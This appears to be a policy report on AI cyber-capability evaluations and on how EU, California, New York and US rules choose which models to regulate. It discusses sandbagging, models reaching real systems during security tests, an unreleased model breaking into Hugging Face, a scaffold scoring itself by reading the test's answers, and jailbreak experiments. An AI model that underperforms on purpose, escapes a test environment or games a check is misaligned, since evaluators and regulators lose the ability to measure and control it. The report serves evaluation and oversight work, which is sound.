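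where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With k = 3 and n = 10, this comes to (4.92 ± 3.43) / 13.84, or roughly 11% to 60%. The method is designed so that about 95% of such intervals contain the model's true success rate. The following table applies it to the results for "The Last Ones".

| Published | Model | Completed runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
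| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| July 2026 | Strongest closed models | 6 or 7 of 10 | 31–83% or 40–89% |

The April results don't establish which model was better, but they show that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could complete the range, since a single success is enough to show this. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected to be six to 18 months ahead of other companies, but GPT-5.5's result came out about three weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. The short gap became part of an argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5's similar scores on various cyber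 benchmarks. Those scores are a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but they are not a good reason to doubt that it was dangerous.

Kimi K3's gap to the closed models is more convincing, although the ten runs are not enough on their own to establish it. If two models were equally good, a difference as large as 1 against 6 would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The average number of steps and the ExploitBench results show the same gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

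More runs would narrow the interval, to 22–40% if a model completed 30 of 100. At £65 each, the extra 90 attempts would cost less than £6,000, a small sum for a company deciding whether to release a model. However, the interval covers only the variation between runs on one network, so even a thousand runs on "The Last Ones" would not show how well the model would do on another.

For some decisions, the wide interval matters less than it might seem. If a model's true success rate is only 11%, an attacker who tries five similar companies has a 44% chance of getting into at least one. If the true rate is 60%, the chance is 99%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that victims don't warn one another. Even so, a regulator worried about cheap, repeated attacks would have reason to act even if the true rate were at the bottom of the range.

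### What Appendix 3 requires

A provider that follows the Code of Practice must test its model to the standards in Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission text requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. These standards apply to the evaluations in the full risk assessment, which a signatory carries out at least before placing a model on the market. Lighter checks during development are exempt.

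Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. The chapter's examples include using enough runs, keeping test answers out of the training data and reading the record of what the model did. External validity means the result is a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A provider can support this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions, as AISI did for Zero Energy. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The appendix sets no minimum number of runs, so a signatory could not cite a rule that ten are enough.

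Signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation. They must match at least the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the relevant risk scenario, and the tools and scaffolds customers are likely to use with the model. If the scenario involves a state-backed group that builds its own scaffold, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, a test through an ordinary chat window would not comply.

Evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures and, where appropriate, to technical information such as the model's written reasoning. They also need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and staff to find the software bugs and refusals that can make a model look weaker than it is. Under the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, from 10 to 13 November, but only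 after spending five months building the range. Twenty days may well be enough to run an existing range and study the results, but not to build a new one once the old one has become too easy.

Team members should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. As qualifications, the appendix suggests a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a recognised evaluation method they developed, or three years of work in the field. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to a reference model or the provider searches early and cannot find anyone suitable. The appendix gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. If the search fails, the provider must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

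An independent evaluator must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management. A firm that earned most of its income from one AI company would probably not qualify, which could be a constraint in a field with few customers. The provider also must not store or analyse the outside evaluators' test runs without express permission. Otherwise it could learn the test's contents and, deliberately or not, train its next model on them.

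### Undefended networks and real victims

AISI describes its earlier ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks, where initial access has already been gained". A model can therefore complete them without getting past outer defences or avoiding detection. The NCSC found in March that models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra improved least at evasion, scoring 52% compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company's staff are monitoring its network, they may shut out an intruder who would otherwise have reached the administrator's account.

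Results from undefended ranges can still be relevant. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and many used cheap open models with existing attack software. Their victims' systems probably resemble "The Last Ones" more than Zero Energy. The easier range may therefore be the better guide to the crime that most organisations face now, and the harder one to whether good security practice will still protect them.

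Each outside connection that makes a cyber range more realistic also makes it harder to seal off. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases the models used basic means, such as exposed login details. Evaluators who remove a model's safeguards to measure its full ability have to make sure that the test network is sealed off.

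### When a test underestimates the model

A model may score low because the evaluators did not elicit its full capability. Riegler and colleagues argue that a provider's test therefore gives a lower bound on capability, because someone with a better scaffold or more computing power may achieve more with the same model. They want providers to publish the test conditions along with the score.

The limit on how many tokens (words and word fragments) a model can read and write during a test can alone decide the result. AISI measures progress partly by a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this horizon, at 80% reliability, was doubling every 4.7 months, down from the eight months it estimated in November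 2025. The February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Under the older limit, AISI would have stopped a typical run after about 3% of the tokens it needed and might have concluded that the model could not solve the range.

The Code requires providers to match the relevant attackers but does not specify those attackers' budgets. For a different purpose, protecting models from theft, it describes a non-state attacker as a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Such a group could pay for thousands of runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. If a provider considered this group a plausible misuser but tested its model with ten short runs, it would struggle to argue that it had matched the group's abilities.

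A model can improve between tests while keeping the same name, so a single evaluation can miss the improvement. In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 for the earlier version. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, but the later version was also the first model to complete another range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

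Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code includes this in its definition of deception and requires techniques that minimise the risk. Test networks are probably easy to recognise because their companies are fictional and no employees log in or send email. Evaluators can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or train it further on the task to see whether hidden ability appears, but neither method is certain to work.

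The possibility of sandbagging casts doubt on low scores much more than on high ones. A model that takes over a test network has shown that it can do so, even if it knew the network was fake. When a model fails, evaluators can't conclude that it lacks the ability until they have considered that it may not have tried, that their scaffold may have been poor or that they may have stopped too early. This makes it much easier to demonstrate a dangerous capability than to rule one out, which is what providers mostly want to do.

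### When a test overstates the danger

A model can get credit for work that other software did. In the experiment by Riegler and colleagues described earlier, the score fell from 9 of 9 flaws to 0 of 9 without the hand-made parts of the scaffold. A flaw counted only if the model's input crashed the program. The model had only 1.2 billion parameters, and the program had about 550 lines of code. With the full scaffold, prepared inputs and conventional pattern matching accounted for seven of the nine flaws. The researchers credited only one flaw to the model, and another component had also found it.

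Riegler and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. They developed the scaffold over five versions against the same nine flaws, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. An early version reported a false 100% because the software had read the answers in the test program's comments. With only one small model and one target, the experiment cannot show whether a stronger model would need the scaffold. Results for Zero Energy suggest that the best models now build much of what they need, but scaffolds still matter for strong models. Riegler and colleagues cite a study of publicly ranked scaffolds in which the same model's pass rate on 89 computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. An evaluator can address this fairly easily by running the model with and without the scaffold and publishing both results.

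Their other experiment examines how safeguard tests are scored. Providers increasingly publish these scores. OpenAI, for example, reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators often use another AI model to decide what counts as a refusal.

Riegler and colleagues sent 225 automated jailbreak attempts to each of two models on three topics, including hacking. An AI judge rated Claude Sonnet 4 as compromised in 40% of the attempts. One of the researchers then read all 90 of those answers and found no usable harmful instructions. The judge had often misclassified neatly structured refusals as compliance. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a different judge put the rate at 60.9%, and manual reading put it at 45.8%.

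Both models were out of date by mid-2026, so the percentages do not measure how current products behave. Only one person read the answers, once, and did not record the individual decisions. That person also skipped answers that the judge had rated as failures, some of which might have been harmful. When three automated graders applied a published scoring guide, they rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers as harmful, so the 0% result depends on a strict definition of harm. The large gap between the two models remained under every method.

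An error of this size could easily change an official decision. Riegler and colleagues give the example of a buyer who rejects any model with a jailbreak rate above 30%. The buyer would reject both models based on the AI judges' scores, but only GPT-4o based on the human reading.

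## Which models and which companies are covered

Tests as elaborate as Zero Energy would be wasted on most general-purpose models, which are too weak to carry out such an attack. Regulators therefore need a rule for choosing which models to test, preferably before release. The EU and California base their rules on the amount of computation used to train a model. The US government chose measured hacking ability instead in a June 2026 executive order.

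### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two thresholds. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore carries systemic risk. The lower threshold is only the Commission's rule of thumb. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

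Specialised models are an exception to the lower threshold. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only fill in damaged or missing parts of images. If someone used it to build a product that made fake nudes, the Act's ban on such systems could still apply. A model trained solely to find and exploit software flaws might also fall outside the model rules, and the Act has no equivalent ban for it.

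For many large language models, a provider can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from the operations needed for each token: about two per parameter to pass it through the model and about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust them. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

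Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's higher threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is presumed under the Act to pose systemic risk. The model reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, but its ability to attack a network doesn't change abruptly at that point.

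The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP.

A provider can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, ten thousand H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

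Providers must count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data, even data they later discard. They may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. A distilled model with 20 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a quarter of the threshold, even if its parent was one of the best hacking models in the world. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) says that distillation, more efficient training and reinforcement learning undermine the compute threshold.

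The European Commission treats all of a provider's work on a model, from the start of its large pre-training run, as development of the same model. Compute from all this work counts toward the threshold, so a model can cross it after release. The rule can also delay the Act's duties. The Commission acknowledges that a product released now under a new name may legally be an older model, which would keep the 2027 deadline for models already on the market.

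The rules cover providers based outside the EU if they supply the model there. They can also cover a model used only inside the company. Under the guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before training ends, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the large training run begins. The main practical advantage of a compute threshold is that officials can learn of a powerful model months before anybody can test it.

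The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecast results. Safeguards do not count in the provider's favour, so a model that can write exploits stays in the systemic-risk category even if its safeguards block such requests. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

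The rebuttal usually depends on whether the model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", which is the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. The European Commission interprets this as a level that rises as the best models improve.

This moving standard could exclude models that are still useful for cyberattacks. A new model that could do no more than complete "The Last Ones", as Mythos Preview first did in April 2026, would now be well behind the best, so its provider might succeed in rebutting the presumption. Yet the model would be just as useful to someone attacking a small company with weak defences. The definition makes sense for studying new dangers, but much less sense for controlling every model that can do serious damage.

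The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data and the training compute. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive. Autonomy and tool use are better indicators of hacking ability than size. A provider may ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but must give new reasons.

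Designation could cover the distilled model described above if officials know how capable it is. Its provider has no duty to notify them, so they would have to find out from outside tests, published benchmarks or an alert.

### Five providers or hundreds of models

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement accompanying the European Commission text, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. Fewer companies than models would be covered, because one provider can have several models, but the number of companies could still greatly exceed 15.

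The chairs proposed raising the threshold, creating a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and exploring criteria other than compute. They also wanted the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most capable models.

Governments asked for changes to the threshold before the duties applied. France wanted it updated by August 2025, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). France and Germany both pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption.

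The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 prioritised a review of the threshold for that year but de-prioritised the criteria for systemic risk. That order is unfortunate, because a higher threshold makes good criteria more important for the models below it. According to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), tens of models were about to pass the threshold in April, and the Commission had not committed to updating it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, which follows the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, still lists the threshold as 10^25.

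The law firm Pillsbury notes that in the United States, California and New York have begun to place duties on developers of frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act to align it with California's law, with the same two thresholds. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

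| Rule | Which models it covers | Revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Indicatively, more than 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language, or images or video from text | None |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP unless the provider rebuts the presumption, or designation | None |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | $500 million for the heaviest duties |
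| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | $500 million |
| US executive order (voluntary) | Advanced cyber capability on a classified benchmark | None |

The model with 20 trillion training tokens would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU, although it used only about an eighth of the compute needed to come under California's law. If the EU adopted California's compute threshold, it would free many developers from the systemic-risk duties, including some whose models help attackers. The revenue threshold protects small companies from costs they cannot afford, but a company's low revenue does not make its model safer.

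### Measured capability as the threshold

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the agencies had until 1 August to do this. The order does not use a compute figure. The director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials, decides which models meet the threshold. Developers may choose whether to take part, and the order rules out using the scheme as a mandatory licence.

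A capability threshold is attractive because regulators worry about what a model can do, and training compute is only a proxy for that. It can cover a small but dangerous model and leave out a large one that cannot break into computer systems. It also keeps its meaning when developers find ways to train models with less compute. An ability can also come from computation that the EU's figure doesn't count, such as the long runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy.

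Under a capability threshold, the evaluators' choice of test can decide whether a model is covered. A law covering every model that scored above 50% on ExploitBench would cover GPT-6 Astra if officials used the original flaws but not if they used the newer ones. Scores also depend on the scaffold and the token limit, and a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has little reason to elicit its model's best performance. A developer can misreport compute too, but officials can check that figure against records of chip use.

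Developers also learn a model's capabilities late. They can forecast benchmark scores from smaller models, but these forecasts are least reliable for sudden improvements, which matter most here. The US order partly deals with this by letting developers consult the government about models still in development.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, and it avoids publishing a guide to what the government considers dangerous. But developers cannot apply a secret threshold to their own models. That may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but in the EU, classification brings binding duties. If the Commission means to reject a provider's rebuttal, the provider has a right to be heard and to see its file. A secret test would be hard to reconcile with that right.

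A sensible arrangement would use compute to decide which models officials examine first and capability to decide which duties apply. The Act already partly does this, since its legal standard is capability and compute only creates a presumption. Recital 111, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, also calls for supplementing the compute threshold with benchmarks. Until the Commission adopts such benchmarks, the arrangement will work poorly for models trained with little compute, because officials have to find those models themselves.

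The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

### When someone else changes the model

Both kinds of threshold are easiest to apply to a company that trains a model and offers it to the public unchanged. But another company may fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) and give it abilities that the original provider never tested.

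Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and comply with the systemic-risk duties.

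For the model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for about 6.7 trillion tokens of further training. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of hacking examples would take only 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.005% of the original compute. That could be enough to change how readily the model helps an attacker, and perhaps how well. The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

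The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a company as a provider if its fine-tuning used little compute but made a model much more dangerous. However, neither the company nor the AI Office could detect that danger from the compute figure. Testing the model's capabilities before and after the modification would be more informative, and some companies that specialise in security models could reasonably do this.

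If the modifier does not know how much compute the original provider used and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For an original model that took 10^26 FLOP, this fallback threshold is a tenth of the ordinary one. Original providers could avoid this by telling their customers how much compute they used.

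It can also be unclear who has modified a model. Many companies fine-tune models through an online service without receiving the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor. That factor could leave responsibility with the original provider, which is usually in a better position to inspect the training data and refuse a dangerous request.

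### Open weights after release

When a company uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the company rather than the repository, so the company's duties at release are clear. But someone who later fine-tunes a copy to remove its refusals will normally use far too little compute to count as a provider.

An open-source licence can do little to prevent misuse. The Commission allows such licences to include proportionate, safety-oriented restrictions on use, but a criminal can ignore them. Moving responsibility to the people who modify copies of a model would not help much either, because many of them are anonymous or outside the EU.

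Riegler and colleagues conclude that a provider should test a model most thoroughly before release when it will have no control over the model afterwards. For an open-weight model, that should include trying to remove the refusals and fine-tuning the model for attacks, since the provider can easily foresee that others will do both. A company that hosts its model can do some of this work later by monitoring use, so it has more duties after release.

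Open-weight models are the hardest case for a regulator that wants to cover only the most capable models. Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models. If closed models move further ahead and Kimi K3's successors fall outside the systemic-risk rules as a result, the EU will impose fewer duties on developers of the models it is least able to control after release.

### Responsibility for the scaffold

A scaffold can greatly increase what a model can do without changing its parameters, as the experiment with nine planted flaws illustrated. Its builder uses no training compute, so the one-third test can never apply. A company that sells a scaffold and model together may be the provider of an AI system, but outside the high-risk categories the Act does not generally require it to test how well that system can attack computers.

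Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do should be responsible for assessing its capabilities. They point out that EU law already ties responsibility to control in other fields. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that puts open-source software into a product must exercise due diligence on that software. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. By analogy, a company that turns a weak model into an effective hacking tool should not be able to rely on the model provider's test results.

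They answer the objection that the AI Act already covers such a company as a system provider. The Act's duties generally depend on placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and a company that uses a scaffold only for internal testing may do neither. The rule on substantial modification also requires an existing high-risk system, which a downloaded general-purpose model may not be. Their proposal would bind evaluators, companies that integrate models, and others who publish or rely on capability figures, but it would not decide who pays when a scaffold causes harm.

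The case for the duty is strongest for sophisticated builders. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better scaffolds. It ran an open-weight model on 192 graphics chips for seven days and found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, two of them critical. The model's provider could hardly have predicted that result from its own tests, but the people who designed the search were looking for such flaws.

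But the systemic-risk rules were written for 5 to 15 providers, while anyone who can program can write a scaffold and share it. A regulator with a few dozen evaluators could not supervise thousands of builders, and the most dangerous ones would not register. Riegler and colleagues accept that criminals will not comply, so they want to keep restrictions on models. The duty they propose would mainly improve the figures that honest companies and officials use.

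A second objection is that the provider should anticipate scaffolds itself. The European Commission already asks signatories of its text to consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, what software others may integrate the model into and how much computing power will be available to run it. If builders had the primary duty, a provider might test its model only in a plain chat window and blame builders for whatever that test missed. The best models also now build many of their own tools, so the provider's tests are more informative and the builder contributes less.

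The burden on small firms depends on what the duty requires. Most could not design a new cyber range, but running an existing one is much cheaper. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, ten runs with a company's scaffold and ten with a standard one would cost about $3,400 in model usage, plus staff time and access to the range. That seems reasonable to require of a company that sells an automated hacking tool, but not of a bookshop that connects a model to its stock list.

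It would therefore be better to keep the main duty with the model provider and add a narrower one for companies whose scaffolds are designed for security work or substantially improve a model's ability to attack. These companies could start from the provider's results and test only the difference their own software makes. The duty would still not cover hobbyists who publish powerful scaffolds for free, so regulators would have to rely on the provider having tested its model with equally good scaffolds.

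## From test results to duties

Article 55(1) of the AI Act sets out four duties, of which only the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks can oblige a provider to act on a test result. The Act does not specify what action each result requires, so the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out a procedure for deciding.

OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support for the voluntary Code in July 2025 and later signed, while Meta refused. The think tank CSET (2025) expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. A provider that does not sign would still have to satisfy the Commission with its own tests, criteria for acceptable risk and incident procedure. CSET regards the Code as a guide to how much rigour officials may expect.

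### Framework, scenarios and estimate

For example, a fictitious company called Alder has signed the Code and trained a model above the EU's compute threshold. It plans to sell access to the model from its own servers. The model takes over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 runs. The network is much like "The Last Ones", and an expert would need about 20 hours to take it over.

Alder's obligations began before that test. The Code, as published on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires every signatory to have a framework, a standing document on how it judges and controls risk. The framework lists the company's risk tiers, which are preset capability levels that require stronger safeguards, and outlines the safeguards for each. It also forecasts when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Alder must complete the framework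 within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

For the model itself, Alder has to identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Every signatory must consider cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and look for other systemic risks.

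Alder next writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. For cyber offence, it might describe a criminal gang of modest skill that extorts money from small firms and a state-backed group that builds its own scaffold to attack a power company. The choice of attackers affects the test results because the Code requires Alder's testers to match the abilities of the attackers in its scenarios. If Alder left out the state-backed group, it could test with simpler tools and would probably get a lower score.

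The analysis combines tests that meet the standards in Appendix 3 with other evidence, such as past incidents, expert interviews and the abilities of competing models. Alder must use this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Under the Code, the estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" or a range of figures. Suppose Alder estimates that, without safeguards, there is a 5–10% chance each year of an attack that costs €200–500 million. The expected loss is then €10–50 million a year.

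Very little of that estimate comes from the cyber range, which measures only how often the model takes over one undefended network from inside. Alder has to estimate the number of attackers and their victims' losses from other evidence, partly by guessing.

### Which tier, and how much margin

The Code requires signatories to define their own tiers in terms of capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the independent evaluation group METR, contains a suitable cyber tier. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take the median human expert eight hours, and if using it costs roughly the same as hiring experts or less. METR warns that the Code does not prescribe this tier and that the framework's suggested safeguards may be insufficient.

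If Alder had adopted this tier, its results would be inconclusive evidence that its model had reached it. The results are above both thresholds (60% against 50%, and 20 hours against eight), but the 95% interval for 6 successes in 10 runs is 31–83%, and a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would complete six or more runs about 38% of the time. One network is also a poor sample of all the tasks an expert might face. Alder could therefore argue, without misreporting anything, that it has not shown the model to be in the tier.

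The safety margin is meant to deal with such arguments. Signatories must allow for tests that fail to elicit a model's full ability, for improvements after the assessment and for safeguards that stop working. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. Alder might read the records of its four failed runs and find that two ran out of tokens while still making progress. Counting those two as successes would be a reasonable margin for incomplete elicitation, and would raise the result to 8 of 10, with an interval of 49–94%.

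A stricter approach is to treat the tier as reached unless the tests rule it out. Under that rule, 2 successes in 10 would be enough, because the interval for that result ends at 51%. OpenAI has followed a similar rule. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. By 1 September, after further tests, it believed that Astra met the threshold.

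Once Alder accepts that its model is in the tier, it must also define a higher tier. A sensible threshold would be the model's ability to take over a well-protected network whose staff are watching for intruders.

### The decision to release

METR's example requires three kinds of safeguard before a company offers such a model to customers. The company must check the identity of anyone who wants the advanced cyber abilities, and may send other people's requests to a weaker model. It must monitor use for signs of crime and ban offenders. It must also make its best effort to filter inputs and outputs and to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

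METR also wants companies to have strong protection against theft before they develop a model in this tier. A company that didn't expect a result of 6 in 10 has already missed that deadline by the time it sees the result, which is a good reason for the Code to require forecasts.

Under the Code, Alder may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Suppose Alder's framework sets a limit of €10 million a year on expected loss. If the safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, the expected loss falls to €1–5 million, and Alder can release the model. If they prevent only half, the expected loss is €5–25 million, which may be above or below the limit.

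The decision therefore depends mainly on how well the safeguards work and on the €10 million limit. Alder has to test the safeguards, including against jailbreaks, and an error as large as those Riegler and colleagues found in automated scoring could change the outcome. Alder chose the limit itself and must justify it in its framework, but the Code contains no figure to check it against.

### Reporting before and after release

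Alder must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office considers Alder to be acting in good faith, Alder can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require Alder to wait for approval.

The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the size of the safety margin, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. For Alder, these might include a published jailbreak that works on most hacking requests, or a new scaffold that makes the model much more reliable. Alder must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model.

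It must also supply all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each evaluation, which is half of the runs on the cyber range. It must include any other run that materially affects its view of the risk, such as the two that ran out of tokens. Officials can then check whether those runs really were close to success.

After release, Alder must monitor how people use the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must update the report at least every six months while the model is among Alder's most capable, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies. If Alder plans a change that would undermine its justification, such as giving the model powerful new tools, it must finish a new assessment before releasing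 the change.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
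| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day Alder first knows or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to the incident. Alder must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one. A harder problem is that a company may never learn of an attack, since criminals seldom reveal which model they used. Alder can at least search the records on its own servers.

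### Tiers that companies write for themselves

The main weakness of this procedure is that Alder defined the tier, chose the margin and set the limit. CSET acknowledges that providers decide how much risk is acceptable, but argues that fixing the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. That is a benefit, but a company can still revise its framework. The Code requires it to explain the changes to the AI Office but does not prohibit a weaker version.

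Companies have removed thresholds before. An early OpenAI framework proposed that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed the measure, and Jackson and colleagues found no stated reason. When xAI published its final framework in August 2025, it left out specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Its Grok 4, released in July 2025, had already exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

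In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its main safety document (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Astra was then approaching the top cyber tier, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both events were good reasons to revise the rules, but it is awkward for a company to rewrite a threshold just as its own model approaches it.

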